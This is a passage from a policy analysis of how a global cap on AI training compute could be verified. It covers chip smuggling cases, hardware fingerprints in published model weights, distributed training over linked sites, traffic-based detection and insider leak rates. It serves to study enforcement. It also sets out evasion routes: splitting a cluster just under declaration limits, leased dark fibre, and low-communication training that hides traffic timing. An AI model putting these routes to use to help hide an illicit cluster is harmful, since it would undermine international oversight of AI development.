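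The second pathway, found in trade data, consisted of 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At the universities' average price of $30,000 a chip, they would amount to about 450 chips. The two pathways together come to about 500 chips, less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's median estimate. Kondi writes that the findings almost certainly understate the true volume, since they cover only chips that the documents mention explicitly and only about six months of government contracts. Even 500 chips would be more than enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP if one buyer had them all.

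The third pathway is opaque ownership, as in the case of Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware by 2025. Kondi finds that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China. Ownership records can justify an investigation, but they can't show where a chip went. Comparing imports with inspections provides stronger evidence. Press reporting quoted by Epoch AI says that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs and that Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. The difference of about 50,000 is the kind of gap that a chip count under a treaty would produce, though it doesn't establish that the missing chips are in China.

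The Department of Justice (2026) says the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity through its own monitoring and opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and US agents inspected the company together with Singaporean police. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that Singapore had begun its own inquiry in February over suspected false declarations in server purchases. In November 2026, the US departments were still promising action against any criminal conduct that "may have occurred". After two years of investigation, with access to the seller's records and the buyer's premises, officials had published no finding on where the chips are.

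### The Super Micro servers

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder, a manager in Taiwan and a contractor of Super Micro, a California server manufacturer. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and posed as their user, while massive quantities went on to China. The contractor pleaded guilty in October (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The co-founder denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

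Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. If these servers contained the mix of chips that Epoch AI assumes for the whole scheme, they amounted to about 29,000 H100-equivalents. That would be enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 100 days.

Several people had doubts before anyone stopped the sales. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that the manufacturer's compliance staff put shipments on hold and ordered audits as the buyer's purchases grew, but two of the defendants allegedly worked to remove the holds. In August 2025, company auditors visited a warehouse where, prosecutors say, the defendants had replaced the missing servers with non-working replicas. Quartz (2026) reports that within days, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry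 and Security (BIS) froze all shipments to the buyer. The department then arranged its own inspection for December, and surveillance cameras recorded the contractor and a broker preparing replicas for it.

The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) credits BIS with a central role in the investigation. Alibaba denies any involvement. An outside expert quoted by Fortune (2026) concluded that the company's compliance staff had apparently not detected the scheme. The two accounts are compatible, since the staff had grounds for suspicion but did not establish where the servers were.

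The alleged replicas show a weakness of inspections that rely on labels and appearance. Inspectors would have had much better evidence if they had switched the servers on or required a signed reply from each chip. They could also have checked the electricity supply, since the indictment says the buyer could not store or use as many servers as it was ordering. Epoch AI puts the purchases at about 80,000 chips, which would need over 100 MW at 1.3 kilowatts each. Satellite images and utility records can confirm a site that large. If a buyer claims to run 80,000 chips but has no such site, that is evidence of diversion.

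The US government already recommends a check of this kind. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) advises exporters to be suspicious if a data centre can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space for the chips it orders, and to give extra scrutiny to sites of 10 MW or more. BIS published the guidance on 13 May 2025, around the end of the weeks when the $510 million worth of servers allegedly left for China.

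Chips can be removed from a site after it passes inspection. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) describes a report that smugglers took chips from data centres abroad for the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek after server companies had inspected the chips there. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and that the claim "seems far-fetched", according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

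### Hardware traces in published models

A finished AI model can contain evidence of the chips its developer used. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026 by a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. Exporting these chips to China requires a US licence. Earlier models from the same four companies match Nvidia's older Hopper generation.

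The method depends on how training begins. A model's parameters, or weights, need starting values, which the software generates with a formula whose output looks random. The formula always produces the same values from the same initial number, called a seed. A GPU divides this work among many parallel workers, called threads, to speed it up. With three threads, the first fills positions 1, 4 and 7; with four, it fills 1, 5 and 9. The number of threads therefore determines where each value ends up.

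Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, gives the numbers for each type of chip. In a large enough job, every processor core on the chip runs 2,048 threads:

| Chip | Cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 and H800 (Hopper) | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200 and GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 |

Training changes most of the weights, but by different amounts. Weights for words that never appeared in the training data stay almost exactly at their starting values, and many others keep a weak statistical relation to theirs. The researchers searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for the one that best reproduced these traces of the starting values. They then tested it on weights they had left out of the search.

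With so many combinations, some will match by accident, and Unemployment Labs expects the best of these to be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. The strongest matches for the six models were between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method was also right for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3, the researchers confirmed the match by generating the values on physical Blackwell chips.

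The researchers identified one alternative, an AMD chip that is also restricted from export to China and can produce the same layouts if someone configures it in an unusual way. Nvidia and AMD chips differ slightly in one calculation, so the researchers checked 377 values in DeepSeek-V4-Flash where the two would disagree. Nvidia's result matched 363 of them and AMD's matched none. The test could not distinguish the chips for the other five models, but the researchers consider AMD very unlikely for those.

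These results are strong evidence that a Blackwell chip created the starting values. They are weaker evidence that Blackwell chips were used for training, because a developer could start a model on one system and train it on another. They do not show how many chips the developer had, where they were or whether anyone broke the law. Tom's Hardware reports a White House official's claim that Moonshot had bought Blackwell servers and used others in Thailand, and notes that renting the chips abroad appears to have been legal.

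If the same chips did the training, their number can be estimated from the size of the model and its training data. Unemployment Labs estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell GPUs for two to three months, with a wider range of 750 to 6,000 GPUs. If each GPU counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, the central estimate implies around 10^25 FLOP. Such a run would be ten times MIRI's proposed limit but legal under a cap of 10^26 FLOP.

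This method needs a model's weights, the numbers inside it, and not just access to a chatbot. Under a compute cap, it would therefore help only after a violator had released the weights. The Chinese companies published theirs for anyone to download, but someone who trained a forbidden model in secret would have good reason to keep it private. The traces also reveal only the type of chip. They can't distinguish an H800, which Nvidia designed for legal sale to China, from a banned H100, or a declared cluster of Blackwell chips from an undeclared one.

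### Delays between diversion and discovery

Most of these cases came to light long after the first chips had moved. The delays below run from the earliest known or alleged activity, except in the last row, where the date of training is unknown.

| Case | Began | Came to light | Delay | Discovered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Late 2023 or 2024 | Freeze in August 2025, charges in March 2026 | Up to 22 months to the freeze, 29 to charges | Company compliance staff and BIS |
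| Megaspeed (suspected) | Imports from 2023 | US inquiry in 2024 | Up to 2 years to the inquiry; no public finding on the chips by November 2026 | Commerce Department |
| Servers sent through Thailand | May 2023 | Charges in March 2026 | 34 months | Federal investigators |
| Shipments in trade data | 2023–2025 | September 2026 | 9 to 44 months | Kondi |
| University purchases | July 2025 to January 2026 | September 2026 | 8 to 14 months | Kondi |
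| Blackwell traces in DeepSeek's models | Weights released in April 2026 | November 2026 | 7 months after release | Unemployment Labs |

China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) says the Super Micro case began around October 2023, while Freifeld gives 2024. The Thai case comes from a Department of Justice announcement about three people who allegedly bought servers in the names of Thai companies.

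In DeepSeek's case, other sources reported the diversion before the technical evidence was available. The press report of smuggled Blackwell chips appeared in December 2025. In February 2026, a US official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on them, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). Neither report came with published proof, but DeepSeek later released the model's weights, and analysis of them partly supplied it.

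Governments also act earlier than public dates suggest. BIS cut off the Super Micro buyer seven months before the charges became public. That would still have been too late to prevent a training run. Servers that arrived in mid-May 2025 and took three months to install could have started a 100-day run in August and finished it in November. The cutoff stopped further deliveries but did not affect chips already in China. All these delays come from discovered cases, so they probably understate how long detection takes.

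### How a global cap would differ

Some of the weaknesses in this record come from US policy, and a treaty could avoid them. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from FDD, a think tank that favours stricter controls, reports that in May 2025 the Commerce Department stopped enforcing a rule that required licences for sales to Chinese companies operating abroad. The department did not clarify whether such sales still needed a licence until 31 May 2026, when it let companies keep using chips they had bought without one. For a year, even an investigator who knew exactly where those chips were might not have known whether to report a violation. Policy has also moved in both directions. Washington relaxed its limits on the H200 in 2026, and in November new rules tightened Chinese access to advanced chips and overseas data centres, as Kok, Yew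 and Ng (2026) report in *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over*.

Enforcement has also been underfunded. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) finds the same pattern of shell companies and false paperwork in four federal cases. It contrasts the sums involved with the small budget of the agency responsible. A larger staff could visit more buyers and return to sites that have already passed an inspection.

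More signatories would probably help most. The United States now depends on governments that have no treaty duty to enforce its export controls. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said Washington had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). Inside China, selling the restricted chips isn't illegal. If China and the transit countries joined a cap, their own police and customs officers could pursue undeclared chips. The rule would also be simpler to check, since any large group of undeclared chips would break it, wherever the chips were. Inspectors in the packaging plants could start from a complete list of new chips, whereas export investigators usually start from a suspicious buyer.

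These advantages apply mainly to companies that break the rules against their government's wishes. A government that wanted a secret cluster would control the police and customs officers who were supposed to find it. It would also leave less evidence in the market. It might buy once, through people it trusted, and publish nothing. Smugglers, by contrast, need customers, so their dealers advertise, negotiate with strangers and sometimes talk to reporters. Half of Epoch AI's model depends on this visible trade, and Kondi's study depends on contracts that Chinese institutions published.

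State buyers may already be using commercial smugglers. In the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), the FBI alleges that the owner of a technology company sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers to the Chinese government. That purchase went through a private middleman, whom US agents could arrest. They would have no middleman to arrest if the chips came from a Chinese factory.

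The 25% exposed share in Epoch AI's model should therefore not serve as the detection probability for a hidden cluster. It is a share of chips, includes discoveries made years later, and comes largely from analogy with financial crime. Enforcing a cap depends on the chance of finding a particular cluster before its training run ends. That chance could be higher than 25% for a company that buys through dealers under a well-staffed treaty, and much lower for a state with its own chip factories.

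Epoch AI's median estimate is that 480,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2025 alone. If a treaty prevented 90% of that smuggling, 48,000 a year would still get through, enough for one cluster of 29,000 and most of a second. To keep the yearly total below one such cluster, the treaty would have to prevent 94%. Under MIRI's limit, 290 H100s are enough for a forbidden run, so it would have to prevent 99.94%. However, smuggled chips go to many buyers, so a violator would have to gather them in one place or connect several sites through a network.

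## Network traffic and training split across sites

The amount of data the chips must exchange determines whether a violator has to gather them all in one place. AI chips exchange a lot of data during training, but hardly any of it has to leave the building. Microsoft describes a training test of a 405-billion-parameter model on 8,192 GPUs. Each GPU could exchange 1,800 gigabytes a second with others in its rack and 100 gigabytes a second with other racks. Together, the links between racks could carry about 6.6 million gigabits a second (Gbit/s).

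The site needs only training data from outside, and it eventually produces a model. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* says Meta trained its Llama 4 Behemoth on more than 30 trillion tokens, which are short fragments of text or other data. At four bytes per token, that is 120 terabytes. Sending that much data over 100 days would take 0.11 Gbit/s, which a fast home connection can carry. The data would also fit on a handful of hard disks. A finished model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes.

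Someone monitoring the cables into an isolated site would see almost no traffic, even if 29,000 chips were training inside. The traffic between the chips would be very informative, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes devices that tap it, but inspectors would have to be in the building to install them.

### Averaging at every step

Outside traffic becomes substantial when several sites train one model. The sites usually divide the work through data parallelism, in which each site holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch of data. Each site uses its share to compute a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction and size of the adjustment to each parameter. The sites then average their gradients and apply the same adjustment, so their copies are identical when the next step begins. Chips in a single data centre update each other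 several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. With very large batches, a step can take several seconds.

A gradient contains one number per parameter, so the traffic is easy to estimate:

average traffic = parameters × bits per parameter / (steps between exchanges × seconds per step)

For a model with 100 billion parameters, the gradient is 200 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter. If a site sends the gradient once per training step and each step takes 10 seconds, its traffic averages 160 Gbit/s. In a ring, where each site passes data to its neighbour, the amount each site sends per step approaches twice the size of the gradient as the number of sites grows. With 20 sites, each sends 1.9 times the size of the gradient, an average of 304 Gbit/s.

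The public internet is far too slow for splitting training across sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years over home connections with upload speeds of 60 megabits per second.

Dedicated optical fibre is fast enough for this traffic. According to Epoch AI, one pair of fibres can carry 64 channels of 800 Gbit/s each, so the average traffic of the 20 sites would fit into a single channel. If the chips had to wait during each exchange, keeping the wait to half a second per step, or 5%, would require about 6,000 Gbit/s, which is eight channels.

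Epoch AI described a much larger hypothetical example, with 23 sites along 4,800 kilometres of fibre and 10 gigawatts of power. The links would have to carry 6 million Gbit/s, but they would delay a 100-day run by at most five days. They would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Distance matters little because a signal covers the whole route in 24 milliseconds.

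Companies already train this way over shorter distances. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) names GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as models trained across several data centres, though the distances are not public. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 GPUs at two sites 1,000 kilometres apart and kept over 96% of its single-site speed.

### Exchanging rarely

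Other training methods need far less bandwidth because sites exchange updates only occasionally. The best known is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the idea to federated learning, in which many phones or computers train a shared model without handing over their data.

Each round of DiLoCo starts with the same model at every site. Each site then trains its copy alone on its own data for many steps, often hundreds, and the copies drift apart. At the end of the round, each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. The sites average these differences and use the result to update the shared model, which every site copies before the next round. The update also has momentum, meaning that it carries over part of the previous rounds' changes. *Decoupled DiLoCo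 for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) says that this greatly improves the model compared with plain averaging.

If each round has 500 steps of 10 seconds, the sites exchange the same 200 gigabytes only every 83 minutes, so average traffic falls from 160 to about 0.3 Gbit/s. Epoch AI reports that the original experiments used up to 500 steps per round with only a small loss in performance.

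Plain DiLoCo lowers the average traffic but not the peak, because sites exchange the whole model at once. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into pieces and exchanges them at different times while training continues. Decoupled DiLoCo also lets sites continue without waiting for each other. A central program merges whatever updates have arrived, and slow sites catch up later. In simulations of a 5-billion-parameter model at eight data centres, keeping the chips busy 90% of the time required 183 Gbit/s with ordinary data parallelism and 3 Gbit/s with Decoupled DiLoCo.

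Compression reduces the traffic further. Douillard and colleagues found that sending each number in 4 bits instead of 16 raised the model's error by only 0.09%, but using 2 bits raised it by 32%. SparseLoCo avoids this limit by sending only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes and saving the rest for later rounds.

### The largest distributed runs

The runs below differ in what they measured, so their efficiency figures are not strictly comparable.

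| Run | Parameters | Sites | Connection | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 | Internet | Chips busy 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 at once | Internet | Chips busy 94.5% of the time |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | 8 groups of chips in four US regions | 2–5 Gbit/s | About the same speed as in one place |
| Nvidia's test | 340 billion | 2 | 1,000 km link | Over 96% of single-site speed |

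The largest of these training runs over the ordinary internet is Covenant-72B. Volunteers with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips each trained the model on 1.1 trillion tokens using SparseLoCo (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Each round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of data exchange. INTELLECT-1, an earlier and much smaller model, needed about 8 minutes of exchange for every 38 minutes of computing.

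Lidin and colleagues list each participant's connection as at most 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads, but these speeds don't fit their other figures. The compression settings imply that each participant uploaded about 2 gigabytes per round and downloaded up to 37 gigabytes. Downloading that much at 500 Mbit/s would take ten minutes, not the reported 70 seconds. The reported time would fit a connection about eight times faster, so they may have meant megabytes instead of megabits. Averaged over a whole round, the traffic was still small, at about 12 Mbit/s out of each site and up to 240 Mbit/s in.

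By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is half of MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 and 0.5% of the compute of a 10^26 run. Even the smallest participant had eight B200s, equivalent to about 20 H100s, so it would have had to declare its chips under MIRI's draft.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that in Google's run the method was more than 20 times faster than ordinary synchronised training over the same links. The technical paper calls this comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large synchronised run would reserve more bandwidth. More usefully, the run showed that 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which existing connections between data centres can provide, was enough to avoid nearly all the delay.

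Splitting training across sites can make each operation contribute less to the model's learning, even when the chips stay busy. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* describes a tradeoff between saving bandwidth and combining the sites' updates well. The loss in training efficiency grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computation, so a developer would need 1.5 times as much to compensate.

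Google's results are better. In tests with eight groups of chips, models of up to 9 billion parameters scored about as well as conventionally trained ones, and the method did relatively better as models grew. Douillard and colleagues acknowledge that their result contradicts *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), whose version of DiLoCo trained worse models than conventional training did. They also saw a slight loss of quality with 16 groups. Covenant-72B scored 67% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 66% for Meta's similarly large Llama 2, but Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the two models learned from different data. Nobody has published a test of DiLoCo near 10^26 FLOP, so the loss of quality at that size is uncertain.

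Epoch AI does not expect bandwidth to stop the growth of internet training runs any time soon. At the end of 2025, the largest internet runs used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest conventional ones, but their computation had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that they could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, based on comparisons with past volunteer computing projects and the Bitcoin network. A run that much larger than Covenant-72B would use between 2.5 × 10^25 and 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, a range that includes the higher cap.

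The main obstacle in this forecast is persuading enough people to contribute chips, which someone who already owned 29,000 H100s would not need to do. Kryś and colleagues therefore distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates all the sites, from decentralised training by a community. A community project is also hard to keep secret because it has to recruit. Covenant-72B's participants registered on a public blockchain, where anyone could count at least 70 of them. A single owner with many sites is the more worrying case for an undeclared cluster.

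### China's linked computing network

China has built a network that could connect such sites. The Future Network Test Facility opened on 3 December 2025, after more than a decade of work. It links 40 cities through 55,000 kilometres of optical fibre, and its computing sites are up to 2,000 kilometres apart. Chinese media say the linked sites are 98% as efficient as a single data centre. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, an article by Introl, which sells data-centre services, repeats the figure but treats it as unvalidated.

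The project's director, Liu Yunjie, told the South China Morning Post that training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes more than 500,000 steps, and that each step takes about 16 seconds on the new network but over 20 seconds longer without it. At 500,000 steps, the run would last about 93 days on the network and more than 208 without it. If the 98% refers to the same kind of run, a single data centre would need 15.7 seconds per step, and the network would add only 0.3 seconds.

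In Liu's other example, his team sent 72 terabytes of data from a radio telescope over the network in under 1.6 hours, a rate of 100 Gbit/s. That equals the average traffic for a 100-billion-parameter model with one 200-gigabyte exchange every 16 seconds. A larger model would need a faster link or compressed gradients. Liu said the same transfer would take 699 days on the regular internet, but this assumes a connection of less than 10 Mbit/s, slower than many homes have.

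An efficiency of 98% is therefore plausible for a few sites with reserved bandwidth, especially since Nvidia reached 96% over half the distance. But the account omits how many sites took part, which chips they used, and whether anyone trained a complete model, so it is weak evidence that all 40 cities can work as one training cluster. The network would matter to a foreign verifier even at a much lower efficiency, because heavy traffic between Chinese data centres would become normal and a state project would carry it.

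### One cluster in 20 places

Splitting the 29,000 H100s in the worked example across 20 sites would put 1,450 at each. Each site would draw about 2 MW, for a total of 38 MW.

| | One site | Each of 20 sites |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 29,000 | 1,450 |
| Power | 38 MW | 1.9 MW |
| Cost | $900 million | $45 million |
| Floor area | 7,600 square metres | 380 square metres |
| Traffic sent, exchange at every step | Almost none | 304 Gbit/s |
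| Traffic sent, exchange every 500 steps | Almost none | 0.6 Gbit/s |

Power use and images lose most of their value for detecting training that is split across 20 sites. Each site would use less than half as much electricity as the average data centre, and would fit on a basketball court. It could use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hotel. Three of the sites together would still use less than 10 MW, the level at which Clymer's image-recognition program stopped finding data centres.

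The power pulse would also be weaker, with the drop between computing phases shrinking from 11 MW at the single site to 0.6 MW at each of the 20. If the sites exchanged gradients at every step, their power use would still rise and fall together, which could help someone comparing readings from many substations. With DiLoCo, each site would keep its own rhythm and pause with the others only once a round, and with Decoupled DiLoCo the sites might not pause together at all.

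Splitting training across 20 sites would increase other signs of it. The owner would need a building, a power connection and staff at each site, and neighbours at any of them might notice something. Each site would hold about 90 times as many chips as MIRI's draft lets anyone keep undeclared, so finding any one site would prove a violation. Its network equipment might then lead investigators to the others.

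If searchers had only a 5% chance of finding each site, and the chances were independent, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

The chances of detecting each site would be independent only if the sites differed from one another. A program that cannot recognise a 2 MW data centre would probably miss all 20. Searchers would also have to sort through many more unrelated buildings of that size.

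Splitting training across sites does not reduce the number of missing chips, and it may increase it. If the efficiency loss that Epoch AI cites for eight sites kept growing at the same rate, 20 sites would need 1.8 times as much computation for the same result. The owner would have to find 52,000 H100s or train for 180 days instead of 100. If Google's better results held at this scale, the efficiency loss could be close to zero. In either case, a chip count would work at least as well as it does against a single site. Scher and Thiergart expect that a treaty would push violators towards distributed training because large sites, though more efficient, are easier to find.

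Splitting causes a more serious problem for a cap of 10^24 FLOP. The 290 H100s needed for a run of that size could be divided among 20 sites, with 14 or 15 at each, just below MIRI's limit of 16. The draft's limit on chips would then no longer enforce its limit on training. A treaty could count linked groups as one cluster, but an inspector at any one group would find no more chips than the rules allow.

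### What encrypted traffic reveals

Encryption hides the content of a message but not how much data moves, when it moves, or which network addresses exchange it. Network operators commonly record all three for network management and billing. Kryś and colleagues suggest that data volumes and addresses might reveal a training run divided among several cloud providers. They expect this to be hard unless the providers share information, because each would see only its own part of the run. They describe work on detecting such runs as preliminary. There are no published detection probabilities or false-alarm rates for this method, so its reliability has to be judged from the traffic itself.

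Traffic volume is a useful sign only if the sites exchange gradients often. A 2 MW building that sent 304 Gbit/s day and night would match the traffic of about 60,000 high-definition video streams at 5 Mbit/s each, and few businesses of that size need so much. With one exchange every 500 steps, the average would equal about 120 streams, which is unremarkable for a data centre. A model with a trillion parameters would need ten times as much traffic in both cases, but 4-bit compression would cut the traffic to a quarter.

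Timing could reveal more. In plain DiLoCo, all the sites exchange large amounts of data at nearly the same moment, then stay quiet until the next round. These exchanges are similar in size, and at INTELLECT-1's pace there would be about 31 a day, or 3,100 in a 100-day run. A pattern that repeats so often can stand out even in a busy network if someone compares records from several sites.

The newer methods weaken this sign, although their designers wanted only to save bandwidth. Decoupled DiLoCo divides the model into 24 pieces of similar size and exchanges one at every step, so the traffic is nearly constant. Kryś and colleagues also note that the interval between exchanges is not fixed, and a longer or less regular one would make the pattern harder to recognise.

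Many legitimate activities produce traffic similar to that of training. Companies copy databases between sites, back up their files every night, and send video to local servers. Laboratories share measurements, as Liu's telescope example shows. Suppose only one pair of data centres in 100,000 exchanged data in a way that resembled training. The world's 11,000 data centres form about 60 million pairs, so roughly 600 pairs would raise a false alarm. Looking for a group of 20 sites that all exchange data together would exclude most of these pairs, but it would require records from all 20 sites.

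The sites may not contact each other directly. Covenant-72B's participants uploaded their updates to a commercial storage service and downloaded each other's updates from it. An internet provider would have seen a customer using online storage. Only the storage company could have seen that the same files went to all the participants.

Some training creates even less distinctive traffic. After the main run, developers often improve a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to good answers. Generating the attempts takes most of the computing power, and other sites can do it with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Epoch AI reports that INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, used four times as much computing power to generate attempts as for the training itself. The generating sites download a new copy from time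 to time and send back text, so their traffic looks much like that of a site answering users' questions.

The route of the fibre is a physical clue that encryption does not hide. Epoch AI estimates that laying new cable underground costs about $60,000 a kilometre. If the 20 sites formed a ring with 50 kilometres between neighbours, the cable would cost $60 million, or 7% of the price of the chips, and the digging would need permits and be visible for months. But the owner of the sites could instead lease unused "dark" fibre, which is already plentiful, at least in the United States. The fibre company would then have a contract but might have no record of the traffic, because the customer would install its own equipment at both ends. A single pair of fibres would be enough, so the cable would look like one serving an office park.

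Internet providers, cloud and storage companies, and owners of fibre are therefore best placed to observe this traffic. A government could order them to hand over a company's traffic records, subject to its privacy laws. Like utilities, they would probably be no help if their own state were hiding the cluster, and traffic between sites in one country may never cross a cable that outsiders can reach. Foreign verifiers would then depend on signals interception, whose effectiveness *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls unclear. For both governments and foreign verifiers, traffic records are more useful for checking a site already under suspicion than for finding one.

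At declared sites, verifiers could limit traffic instead of interpreting it. Scher and Thiergart propose letting a group of chips (128, for example) exchange data quickly with each other while limiting their outside connection to the bandwidth needed to answer users in text. This would stop declared chips from helping with a hidden run. The limit would have to be strict, because each group of eight chips training Covenant-72B uploaded only about 12 Mbit/s on average. If compression improved, verifiers would have to lower the limit further.

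## Insiders, purchases and payments

The owner of an undeclared cluster has to hire people and buy equipment, even though encryption can hide the traffic between its sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists who would know something about such a cluster: AI researchers and engineers, the officials who order the project, the staff who design, build, maintain and guard the site, suppliers of chips and energy, and employees in finance, procurement and legal departments. A landlord or a banker may also notice something odd without knowing what the site is for.

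The number of insiders could easily reach several hundred. The papers that introduced three leading models credit 287 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out most builders and suppliers. A secret project could need fewer people, since it has no customers to serve and can copy published methods. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces, though a split cluster needs staff at every site.

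### A simple leak model

Suppose that each of n people has the same chance p of revealing the project in any year, independently of the others. The chance P of at least one leak within t years is then:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

The term 1 − p is the chance that one person stays silent for one year, and the project stays secret only if all n people stay silent for all t years. If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking per year, the chance P of a leak within five years is about 92% with 500 people and about 22% with 50.

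The 0.1% is only an illustration, and the best-known attempt to measure p gives lower values. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) estimated p from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's (NSA) internet surveillance programme PRISM; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, then calculated p from the number of people and years involved. This gives about 0.0004% a year for PRISM (30,000 people over six years) and 0.0245% a year for the FBI laboratory (500 people over six years).

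| Yearly leak chance per person | 500 people, 5 years | 50 people, 5 years | 500 people, 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (illustration) | 92% | 22% | 13% |
| 0.0245% (FBI) | 46% | 6% | 3% |
| 0.0004% (PRISM) | 1% | 0.1% | 0.06% |

Grimes wanted a lower bound on the chance that any one insider leaks in a given year, so he assumed the NSA's entire staff knew about PRISM. If only 300 of them knew, the estimate would be a hundred times higher, and a group of 500 would have a 64% chance of a leak within five years.

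His formula also differs slightly from the one above. It treats the chance of a leak within a year as a rate, so the expected number of leaks never exceeds one a year, however large the group. For 500 people at 0.1%, it gives 86% instead of 92%. An article in Little Atoms reported that several statisticians thought his mathematics was wrong. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed the equations for groups whose size changes over time but did not change his results for groups of constant size.

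*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) raises more basic objections. Grimes sampled only secrets that came out, which makes p too high, but counted whole institutions as insiders, which makes it too low. Nobody knows which error is larger. The three cases also have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers even published their results in medical journals while the study was running.

A leak doesn't always expose a secret. Frederic Whitehurst, who revealed the FBI's forensic failures, had written hundreds of letters to his superiors before the scandal broke. Verifiers looking for a cluster have an advantage, because they can check a tip that includes an address.

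Hagen also notes that many conspiracies succeed with only temporary secrecy. A violator might need to stay hidden only until the training run ends. Over a 100-day run, even the 0.1% rate gives just a 13% chance of a leak. But a new data centre takes about two years to build, and the builders could also leak the secret. If 500 people know throughout construction and the run, the chance rises to 68%.

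### Selection, fear and compartments

The formula's weakest assumption is that leaks are independent. Suppose that half of all secret projects have a leak chance of 0.2% per person a year and the other half practically never leak. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance that a project of 500 people leaks within five years falls from 92% to 50%, and adding more people barely raises it because half of the projects practically never leak at any size.

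Projects could differ this much partly because leaders choose people they trust. A leak rate from ordinary institutions may therefore be too high for a carefully vetted team. But a standard US government background check alone can take months or even years, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*

If a state punishes the families of people who talk, fear makes all 500 less likely to do so. The online essay *EA is underestimating intelligence agencies and this is dangerous* argues that intelligence officers rarely sell secrets because they assume any buyer is probably their own agency testing them. Fear can also disappear for everyone at once, for example when a government falls.

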